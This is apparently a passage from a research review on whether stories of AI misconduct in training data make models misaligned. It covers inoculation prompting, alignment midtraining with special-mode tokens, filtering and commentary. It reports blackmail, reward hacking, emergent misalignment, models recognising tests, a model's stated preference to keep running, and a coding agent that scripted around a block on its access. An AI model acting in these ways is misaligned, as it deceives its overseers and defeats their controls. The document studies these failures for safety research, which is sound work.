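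Several differences could explain why fiction worked for Anthropic and not for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are much more capable, so they may be better at applying a lesson from an unrelated plot. Anthropic's stories were also written to show an AI acting on particular principles, whereas the rewritten novels added a kindly companion to a plot about something else. The fall from 65% to 19% came from stories and other documents together, so it is unknown how much the stories contributed.

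Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result from conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the temptation. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

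Of the training material developers have described, this is perhaps the closest to a refutational defence. The conversation includes a motive for doing wrong and a considered reply, and the assistant never does anything wrong. This avoids the main problem with failure stories, because the model can learn the objection to an AI's misconduct without learning to write the misconduct. But Kutasov and colleagues did not compare this material with equally good advice on dilemmas that involve no temptation, so its success may come from practice in ethical reasoning generally.

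Their work is also a reason to be cautious about tests that resemble the training data. After training on artificial scenarios much like the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The same concern applies to the results of Tice and colleagues, who generated their documents directly from the test questions. Their textbook questions only partly remove this concern.

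Geodesic Research, the non-profit organisation that led the study by Tice and colleagues, reports that frontier labs now use its work on alignment pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments that trained a model similar to o4-mini on the synthetic documents after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. It notes that Tice and colleagues left open whether the effect scales to frontier models, whether it lasts through the training that teaches models to reason, and whether it changes behaviour in realistic tasks that involve taking actions.

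### Resistance to harmful training

Tice and colleagues also applied two kinds of further training to find out how durable the effects were.

They first trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. The models generally kept the rates of misconduct they had after post-training, and the good-conduct models kept their advantage.

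The second was an attempt to cause emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then asked them open questions on other subjects. All four became broadly misaligned. For example, the good-conduct model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. No version of the pretraining text gave consistently better results than the others.

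This is the study's closest equivalent to McGuire's attack, and neither kind of document protected the model. The result is evidence against the idea that seeing misconduct throughout pretraining makes a model resistant. It is weaker evidence against the clearer-target explanation, because a model that represents misconduct distinctly might be easy to push toward misconduct or away from it.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a more artificial experiment. It used invented data with two variants of each behaviour, trained small models towards the first variant, and then tried to make them misaligned. The share of the second variant in pretraining had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread from easy tasks. Invented data let the researchers vary the pretraining mixture many times, which would be too expensive with full-sized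 language models, but it can't represent what a story conveys.

Results conflict for documents that deal with the bad behaviour more directly. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that emergent misalignment disappeared when pretraining-style documents broke the association between reward hacking and being a bad AI. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested documents with a similar message, that reward hacking is compatible with good values. The model adopted this belief and maintained it in debate and under adversarial prompting, but misalignment still spread when the model learned to hack. Training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable did prevent most of the spread.

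Both sets of documents excuse the misconduct rather than criticise it, so a model that learns to cheat need not conclude that it is bad in other ways. Criticising the misconduct might have the opposite effect. If a model has learned that only untrustworthy AIs cheat, and further training then rewards it for cheating, it may infer that it is untrustworthy. No experiment has tested this with failure stories, and the risk has no obvious equivalent in research on people.

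Members of Geodesic have since tried to limit the spread in another way. Young describes midtraining Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on documents in which AIs misbehave in a special mode, indicated by a new token, and otherwise behave well. This allowed misalignment to generalise selectively. The documents seem to have helped by teaching the model when misconduct applies, rather than why it is wrong.

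### Costs and the missing comparison

The good-conduct documents slightly reduced general ability. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only late in training. The misconduct documents caused a similar drop, to 46%, when they appeared throughout, so the loss probably comes from adding so much synthetic text and not from its moral content. Random differences between runs may also explain some of the loss.

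Better post-training might make the documents less necessary. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B, an existing model of about the same size that had none of these documents. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2 chose misconduct 8% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about good conduct throughout training. The comparison isn't exact, because OLMo 2 is more capable and was trained differently, but it suggests that the second model's 25-point advantage over the unfiltered model partly reflects weak post-training.

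The researchers acknowledge that their post-training was simple and included no reinforcement learning. Geodesic now thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment. The researchers also acknowledge that a choice between two written options shows what a model is inclined to choose, not what it would do with real tools. Their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

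The biggest gap for the question of inoculation is the lack of a comparison between training on misconduct that is criticised and training on the same misconduct told without criticism. The misconduct documents include both kinds. Of the six samples in the paper, three treat the behaviour as a safety problem and discuss safeguards, while a film synopsis and a passage from a thriller are fairly sympathetic to an AI that misleads its evaluators. The model trained on misconduct documents throughout may have benefited from the critical ones, the uncritical ones, or neither.

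Researchers could run a better test using the documents that Tice and colleagues have released. They could sort the misconduct documents by how they treat the AI's behaviour, or write two documents for each dilemma that differ only in their criticism. Full pretraining costs about $35,000 per model. Adding each set in the last billion tokens would take a tiny fraction of the computing, so researchers could afford many runs and measure how much the results vary by chance. But the reversal appeared only when misconduct was present throughout pretraining, so a test at the end of training might miss it.

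## Is inoculation prompting the same mechanism?

Inoculation prompting, which van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommended for medical misinformation, works by asking a model to misbehave during training. It shares a name with McGuire's method, and both use a bad example to prevent a bad result, but they are less similar than the name suggests.

Two groups developed the method separately and published it on the same day in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the name came from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) adopted it after learning that both groups were testing the same idea.

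### Asking for what you don't want

Suppose a developer has a set of example answers that teach something useful along with something unwanted, and can't easily separate the two. Before each example, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted part. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed. It still often wrote in capitals, but in English, although the training data contained no English answers in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead,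 the model wrote Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The two traits don't always separate completely. The request for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 capitalise less. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the test prompt told it to be concise, but 35% of the time when the prompt called it a helpful assistant.

### Keeping a narrow fault from spreading

Inoculation prompting has drawn attention mainly as a defence against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow when a model is trained on a narrow fault. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to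 code. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counting the misaligned answers.

Tan and colleagues reproduced broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or answers that expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The last set had this effect even though nothing in it was harmful. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction was about malice and not bad code.

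Wichers and colleagues were more interested in whether a model could still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained models in four settings and tried several instructions in each. For each instruction, they measured how strongly it brought out the unwanted behavior before training and how well it protected the model against that behavior when used in training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these two measures.

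| Useful skill | Unwanted habit | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting people | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

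In every setting, a suitable instruction reduced the habit with little loss of skill. In a further coding experiment, Qwen 2 7B was trained only on answers that cheated. With two of the four instructions, it solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had probably learned the answer format and Python syntax from the examples without learning to cheat.

### Why a request might protect a model

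Both groups explain this by how much training has to change the model. Suppose a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1% normally and 95% when the prompt asks for Spanish. If we treat the reply as a single choice, its loss is −log(0.01), or 4.61, without the request and 0.05 with it, so training has little to change when the request is present. Tan and colleagues say that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

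The correlations support this account, since the instructions that best brought out a habit tended to be the ones that protected against it. Tan and colleagues also tested it by creating a new association. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, each preceded by "You are Alice", and the model still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Without the first stage, the Alice prompt gave no protection, and the model answered in German when told "You are Bob". So the prompt works by calling up something the model already associates with the behaviour.

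Some results don't fit this explanation as well. Qwen 2 7B hardly followed instructions before training, and none of the requests to cheat made it cheat, yet some still protected it from learning to cheat. Tan and colleagues also studied a model that became fond of owls after training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. The instruction "You hate owls" prevented this, but an instruction about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the sentence.

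In the discussion under the joint announcement, a researcher on the Wichers paper describes giving up the project's original theory that the request keeps the model obedient by making its instructions match the rewarded behaviour. The researcher now thinks that the request makes the model act worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". Another commenter prefers the simpler explanation that the instruction limits what the model learns to similar prompts. The two explanations predict much the same results in these experiments, and neither paper shows which is right.

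### What is missing from McGuire's account

Inoculation prompting contains no refutation, so the model need not learn that the behaviour is wrong. It also has no counterpart to threat, since nothing warns the model that its good habits are open to attack, and the model practises only the misconduct.

The difference matters most when the attack is repeated. McGuire's students kept most of their belief when they met the same arguments again, whereas a model given its training instruction again often follows it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions required a distinctive answer format. When asked to give its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

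A model trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never adopted one when tested without a system prompt. When the test included the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. These figures exclude one of the ten training runs, which failed to suppress the persona at all.

A psychologist who inoculated people and then found them three times as likely to give in to the original argument would call the treatment a failure. A developer may still count the same result in a model as a success, because few users will type that instruction. But the model has tied the behaviour to a context rather than rejecting it, so quarantine is a better medical comparison than vaccination.

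### What the two methods share

The two methods are still alike in that the context of a bad example determines what the learner takes from it. An objection that would weaken a belief on its own can protect the belief when it comes with an answer. The effect of training on insecure code also depends on context. In the original study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code after changing the users' messages to say that they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned in the standard tests. Given a legitimate reason for the code, the model no longer needed to assume that the assistant meant harm.

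Tan and colleagues think this is a case of inoculation prompting. Their evidence is that models trained on the educational version still write insecure code, and that mentioning a cybersecurity class at test time brings back some of the broad misbehaviour.

Reasoning in the training examples may provide the same kind of context. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they tested the model with that instruction, 18.4% of its answers to the eight open questions were misaligned. The figure was 3.1% for a model whose training examples included reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer". But it was 6.3% for a model trained on the same examples without the reasoning, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

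The similarity between psychological inoculation and inoculation prompting supports the general idea that the text around the misconduct matters in AI failure stories. But the two methods call for different text. A refutation explains why an act was wrong, while an inoculation prompt gives a reason for the act that doesn't reflect on the assistant's character. A story that condemns an AI's lie but treats lying as natural for AIs does only the first. It may be good criticism and still teach the model that AIs lie.

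### Leakage, wording and cheating that remains

Prompts other than the training instruction can often trigger the behaviour too. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated during training on insecure code. In Dubiński and colleagues' version of that experiment, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" had this effect, though it did not cause misalignment in the original model. The Hitler persona returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite of the training instruction. Results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different training instruction for the same data, only prompts that closely resembled that instruction triggered the behaviour.

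Leakage is smaller when a model trains on its own answers. After training on false trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction and none under the harmless or opposite instructions. After training on another model's answers, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the original instruction. This may partly explain why the method looks better in Anthropic's training. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it to reduce emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun to use it in training Claude. In that reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and reasons before it answers.

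Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that if every training example carries the request, as in the standard method, the model never sees the good behaviour without it. They set aside 5% of the data as clean examples, gave these varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The remaining examples kept the request. On average across six combinations of models and habits, this reduced leakage and preserved more of the useful behaviour. Repeating the clean examples with the request still attached helped less. Leakage rose substantially when bad examples got into the clean group by mistake.

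Small changes of wording can also greatly weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against flattery with "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that, for models trained on insecure code, "You are malicious" nearly eliminated broad misalignment, while "You are evil" reduced it much less.

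The two groups also disagree about mixed data. Tan and colleagues used a dataset of half secure and half insecure code, with a trigger marking the insecure half. A general instruction to be evil gave little protection, and they concluded that an instruction has to fit all the examples it accompanies. Wichers and colleagues added a request to cheat to a dataset in which only half the answers involved cheating, and the request worked well. This disagreement would matter for pretraining, where good and bad conduct often appear in the same document.

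A developer also has to know about the fault in advance to ask for it. Wichers and colleagues list other drawbacks. In early experiments, longer training weakened the protection, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave on request.

Finally, *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, a proposal posted online, notes that the models in Anthropic's study still cheated after inoculation and remained somewhat misaligned. It adds that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with the method, still cheats on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones. The insecure-code results suggest this may be because an instruction can keep a fault from turning into general malice without removing the fault.

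### Moving the idea into midtraining

An ordinary inoculation prompt depends on associations the model already has. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to create the association first. This is the Geodesic experiment with AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token.

The documents come close to being critical failure stories. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights, and the assistant, in its special mode, recommends rest and ibuprofen. In a note, a researcher explains that the answer plays down signs of a possible heart emergency. Outside this mode, the researcher adds, the assistant would have told the user to get urgent care. The researcher criticises the answer but also blames the mode for it.

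O'Brien and colleagues trained Nemotron 120B, a base model, on 300 million tokens of such documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After general chat training, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations full of risky advice, with a system prompt that put the model in the special mode. Outside that mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but none of the documents. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

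Documents about harmless quirks, such as an AI that relates everything to baking while in the special mode, also lowered broad misalignment, by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning that the mode changes how an AI behaves, even when the documents don't discuss misconduct. In reinforcement learning, however, the harmless documents did not protect the model. A mixture of documents covering several kinds of misconduct protected it more consistently than inoculation prompting, succeeding in every run, though prompting did better when the model also had to learn to follow formatting instructions.

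The experiment can't tell us what the criticism added, because the researchers didn't test the same documents without the notes. Their results on dosage are more informative:

| Tokens of special-mode documents | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

Ten million tokens had little effect, so the documents helped more up to a point and then helped less. A classical inoculation might behave this way, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest another cause. Every document describes misconduct and restricts it to the mode, and models are poor at learning negations and conditions from text. With enough documents, a model may learn the misconduct more strongly than the restriction. Critical failure stories would carry the same risk.

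The new token did not prevent leakage either. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, about the same as in the unprotected model. "Sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one, although the researchers had tuned it only for the 120-billion-parameter model.

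### Stories about AIs that cheat but mean well

The online proposal would go further by adding synthetic pretraining documents about AIs that exploit flawed rewards but are otherwise good. It builds on Anthropic's persona selection model, which holds that post-training gives a model evidence about which character it is playing. If the model cheats during post-training, the cheating is part of that evidence. Its training text contains many good AIs and many evil ones, but hardly any that cheat and are otherwise good, so an evil character best explains the cheating.

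Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 98.9% probability to being a good AI that almost never cheats, 1% to being evil, and 0.1% to being good but prone to cheating. Suppose also that the first kind cheats once in a thousand chances and the other two cheat nine times in ten. After one instance of cheating, Bayes' rule puts the probability of being evil at about 83%. If the new documents had raised the third probability from 0.1% to 10% and lowered the first to 89%, the probability of being evil after cheating would be only about 9%, and the probability of being good but prone to cheating would be about 90%.

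The proposal concedes that the documents might also make cheating more common by bringing it to mind earlier in reinforcement learning. In the discussion below the proposal, one reader asks whether AIs that cheat with good intentions might be more likely to become schemers than AIs trained to resist cheating. The author replies that developers should still train models not to cheat, and that the documents are a fallback in case this fails. Earlier experiments with documents that excuse reward hacking gave conflicting results.

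This proposal seems to conflict with critical framing, because it makes cheating compatible with good character while critical framing condemns it. A story could do both by explaining why the cheating was wrong and showing that the AI responsible is otherwise honest and accepts correction.

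## What should developers do with AI failure stories?

Developers can remove AI failure stories from their training text, label them as bad examples, add commentary to them, outweigh them with stories of good conduct, or leave them alone. Each option rests on a different assumption about how the stories affect a model, and only adding commentary depends on an effect like inoculation.

| Option | What it assumes about failure stories |
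|---|---|
| Remove | They do harm, and a model can manage without them |
| Label | They do harm unless the model can tell which examples are bad |
| Add commentary | They can help if the text also answers the misconduct |
| Outweigh | They matter less than good examples do |
| Leave alone | They matter little, because later training decides how the model behaves |

### Turner's case for acting

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) wanted AI companies to test whether pessimistic writing about AI makes models worse, and to act quickly if it does. Turner suspects that it does, partly because many kinds of misconduct that researchers now see in models closely match what safety writers had predicted online, as Transformer reports. The writing may have caused the misconduct, but the writers may also have predicted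 well, or researchers may be finding only what they look for.

During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from an experiment that Anthropic had published, probably because it had trained on the transcripts. It mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from the experiment. Anthropic had to take further steps to stop this. So a particular text can affect a model's behaviour, though we can't tell from this case whether fiction in general makes models deceptive.

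Turner's possible remedies include filtering, giving more weight to positive text, controlling what a model associates with itself, and *conditional pretraining* (training on labelled text). A more technical one, *gradient routing*, keeps what a model learns from chosen text in one part of the network, which developers can later disable. All of these change how companies train models, and Turner doesn't ask people to stop writing about AI risk.

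### Removing the stories

Some advocates of filtering want companies to remove most AI safety writing, general discussion of AI and fiction about hostile machines from the training text, and to add millions of generated stories in which AIs help and protect people. They reason that a model trained to see itself as an AI will draw on the AI characters it has read about, and that post-training won't completely erase their influence. They also point out that changing the training text takes few resources compared with inventing a new way to train models.

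Of the proposal's two halves, adding good examples has more support than filtering. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, filtering reduced misconduct, but adding good examples to unfiltered text reduced it much more.

Filtering may also remove what a model needs to recognise misconduct. A broad filter would delete much of what people have written about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. A model that had never read about reward hacking might be slower to try it. But if it discovered a cheat during reinforcement learning, it would know little about why developers object to cheating. It would also be less useful for safety research, or for advising a government on AI.

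Minder and colleagues compared a filtered model, which learned nothing from documents that a classifier had scored as harmful, with models that learned from those documents with comments added throughout pretraining. The filtered model made worse choices in moral dilemmas. The documents were harmful web pages of all kinds, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI stories.

A filter might also miss the source of the problem. Researchers searched a model's training text for the passages that most influenced its statement that it preferred to keep running. The most influential passage involved HAL 9000, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. No filter for AI stories would catch the second passage, and removing every account of a person trying to survive would be absurd. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent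 misalignment, models can also combine training examples that each look harmless and infer a bad character from them.

The case for narrow filtering is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model with no access to descriptions of security measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. These details help a model avoid detection and do little to explain why deception is wrong, so even a developer who believes in inoculation could remove them.

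Transformer supports this with figures from Redwood. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred in less than 10% of cases that it was being tested, while Sonnet 4.5 said so in more than 80%, probably because its training had included similar tests. But this is weak evidence for filtering web data. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios much like its misconduct tests, so Anthropic may have created much of the problem itself.

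### Labels and commentary

With conditional pretraining, a developer labels stories as good or bad and later has the model behave according to the good ones. Transformer argues that this method tolerates more missed stories than filtering, which it says works only if the filter catches roughly 90% of the problematic text. A model that has learned what "bad" stories have in common could recognise others that nobody labelled.

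A label works only if the model connects it to the text that follows. *Negation neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), which O'Brien and colleagues cite, found that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from their training text, so a model might learn a bad story and ignore its label. A newly invented token might work better than an ordinary word, because it has no earlier meaning to interfere and developers can prevent the model from generating it. But ordinary phrases such as "quarantine mode" brought back much of the behaviour that O'Brien and colleagues' token was supposed to contain. A label that works also becomes a switch for bad behaviour, which developers then have to keep other people from finding.

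Adding commentary to AI failure stories gives the model more to learn from. One suggestion is to have an AI add comments to worrying text, saying that the outcome would be awful, that it isn't certain to happen, and that a good AI would act differently. In the closest test of this so far, Minder and colleagues added comments to harmful documents. The comments clearly affected the model's values. Models trained with comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models with no comments, or only late ones, favoured learning and creativity.

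Some of the lessons also carried over into the finished assistant. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of their constitution, then asked questions that would normally lead the model to cite them. The model trained with comments still cited these articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the model trained without comments never cited them. So the model had kept something it could only have learned from the comments, although citing a principle is easier than following it.

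It is less clear what the comments should say. In a smaller model, comments that included reasons for refusing led to better choices in the dilemmas, but worse scores on the constitution test and less resistance to jailbreaks. A refutation of an AI's argument for lying might have similarly mixed effects, but nobody has yet added one to existing failure stories and measured the result.

### Outweighing them with good conduct

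Positive stories are the best-supported option, but they may not work by inoculation. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to their other training documents. The stories showed characters with good "mental health", such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the other documents alone. Many of the stories showed ordinary conversations with users and contained no argument for misconduct to refute. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have done as well.

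Results from OpenAI are less encouraging. Its researchers trained one model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good conduct, another on the same amount of their documents about misconduct, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, without any safety training.

On the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the good-conduct model still did best and the misconduct model worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most of the more realistic chat tests, these two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of document. On tasks that involved taking actions, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The good-conduct model did better on a blackmail test, but the misconduct model did better on a test of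 concern for human well-being.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment failures more salient, so that a model learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. If so, the subject of the documents matters more than whether the AI in them behaves well, and neither imitation nor refutation explains much of the effect. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that documents about AI safety make models better at recognising tests.

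Adding good examples can also hide a problem. According to Qureshi's summary, Evans tested whether diluting bad training data with good data prevents misalignment, and found that dilution may only conceal it. The misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the bad data. A developer who uses good examples to outweigh failure stories should therefore test the model in situations like those in the stories.

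### Leaving them alone

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI develops goals of its own, and some readers objected that publishing it could help bring that about. The group replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and will matter more as companies spend more on it. It cites an analysis suggesting that training in reasoning would grow from between 1% and 10% of computing to about half by 2026. It admits that there is no formal argument that post-training shapes more of a model's values when it takes a larger share of the computing.

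It also argues that a model can learn to misbehave without any stories, because training on hard tasks rewards success and can lead the model to treat everything else as an obstacle. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after a user had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change themselves. If this account is right, neither filtering nor inoculation by stories would address the main cause of misconduct.

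In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, documents about a cheating Claude led to more cheating. This doesn't change the group's view, because the documents were unusually salient and because realistic post-training removed most of the effect.

Anthropic has since put more blame on the stories, with its researchers tracing Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). But in their fuller account, Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in safety training. One of their remedies was to add descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises. The model then improved faster on the misconduct tests, even though the exercises never required the tools. This supports AI Futures Project's view that developers should fix post-training first, although it also suggests that pretraining matters wherever post-training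 has left a gap.

The group's most practical argument is that a single story makes up very little of a model's training data. A 5,000-word story contains about 7,000 tokens, roughly one part in 800 million of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. That should reassure a novelist, but a company has to decide what to do with all the stories at once. The group also mentions an exception for text about a specific model that a later model may identify with. The transcripts that affected Claude 4 were of this kind, so companies have good reason to be careful with published accounts of their own models misbehaving.

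AI Futures Project and Turner disagree about how likely failure stories are to do serious harm, but much less about the remedy. If the harm occurs, both would have companies change the training data rather than ask people to stop discussing the dangers of AI.

### Combining the options

Tice and colleagues suggest that the best approach may sometimes be a hybrid that adds good examples, puts existing discussions of misalignment in a better context, and filters out especially harmful material. This avoids the worst drawback of broad filtering, since the model can still learn what misconduct is. But they tested only adding examples and filtering, and their filter was much broader than the one the hybrid calls for.

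Some of the three parts have better evidence than others, so developers shouldn't treat them as equally urgent. Good examples should come first, preferably of an AI facing a temptation and explaining why it won't give in. These are useful whether models learn by imitation or by something closer to inoculation. Removing details of monitoring and tests is a sensible precaution that takes little effort. Adding commentary to the remaining stories is still experimental, so developers should compare it with leaving them unchanged.

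### How to test the result

If the analogy with people holds, research on prebunking suggests that developers should measure both harm and excessive caution. People who played the game Bad News caught more fake headlines but often became more suspicious of true ones. Developers should therefore test a model trained on annotated failure stories with legitimate requests that resemble misconduct, such as writing a thriller about a lying AI. If the model's job is to check other AIs, they should also count how often it accuses an honest one.

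The test cases should include justifications for misconduct that no training story has answered, just as McGuire's experiments included new arguments. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated five of its seven rules. The models followed those five rules almost perfectly, but so did models that had not been trained on the documents, so a test limited to those rules would have missed the documents' effect on the other two. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI applying them.

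Developers also need to repeat the tests after further training. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, the model trained on this version followed the charter 13% of the time, despite earlier training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter.

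In conversation, the two models described the charter with about the same accuracy and endorsed it about equally often. This resembles McGuire's paper tiger effect, where the students who were most confident before an attack were poorly protected against it. The charter is an invented set of trading rules, and most conditions had only one training run, so the exact figures may not apply to honesty or deception. Even so, developers clearly need to do more than ask a model about its values.

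Later training can weaken a lesson even when the subject is unrelated. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a model learned a value from synthetic documents, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models made worse choices, although those that had seen comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

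Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought that rate back to about 2% and restored most of the models' other scores. The closest equivalent in people is a booster, a brief reminder that makes prebunking last longer. Developers could likewise include some annotated failure stories in each later stage of training.
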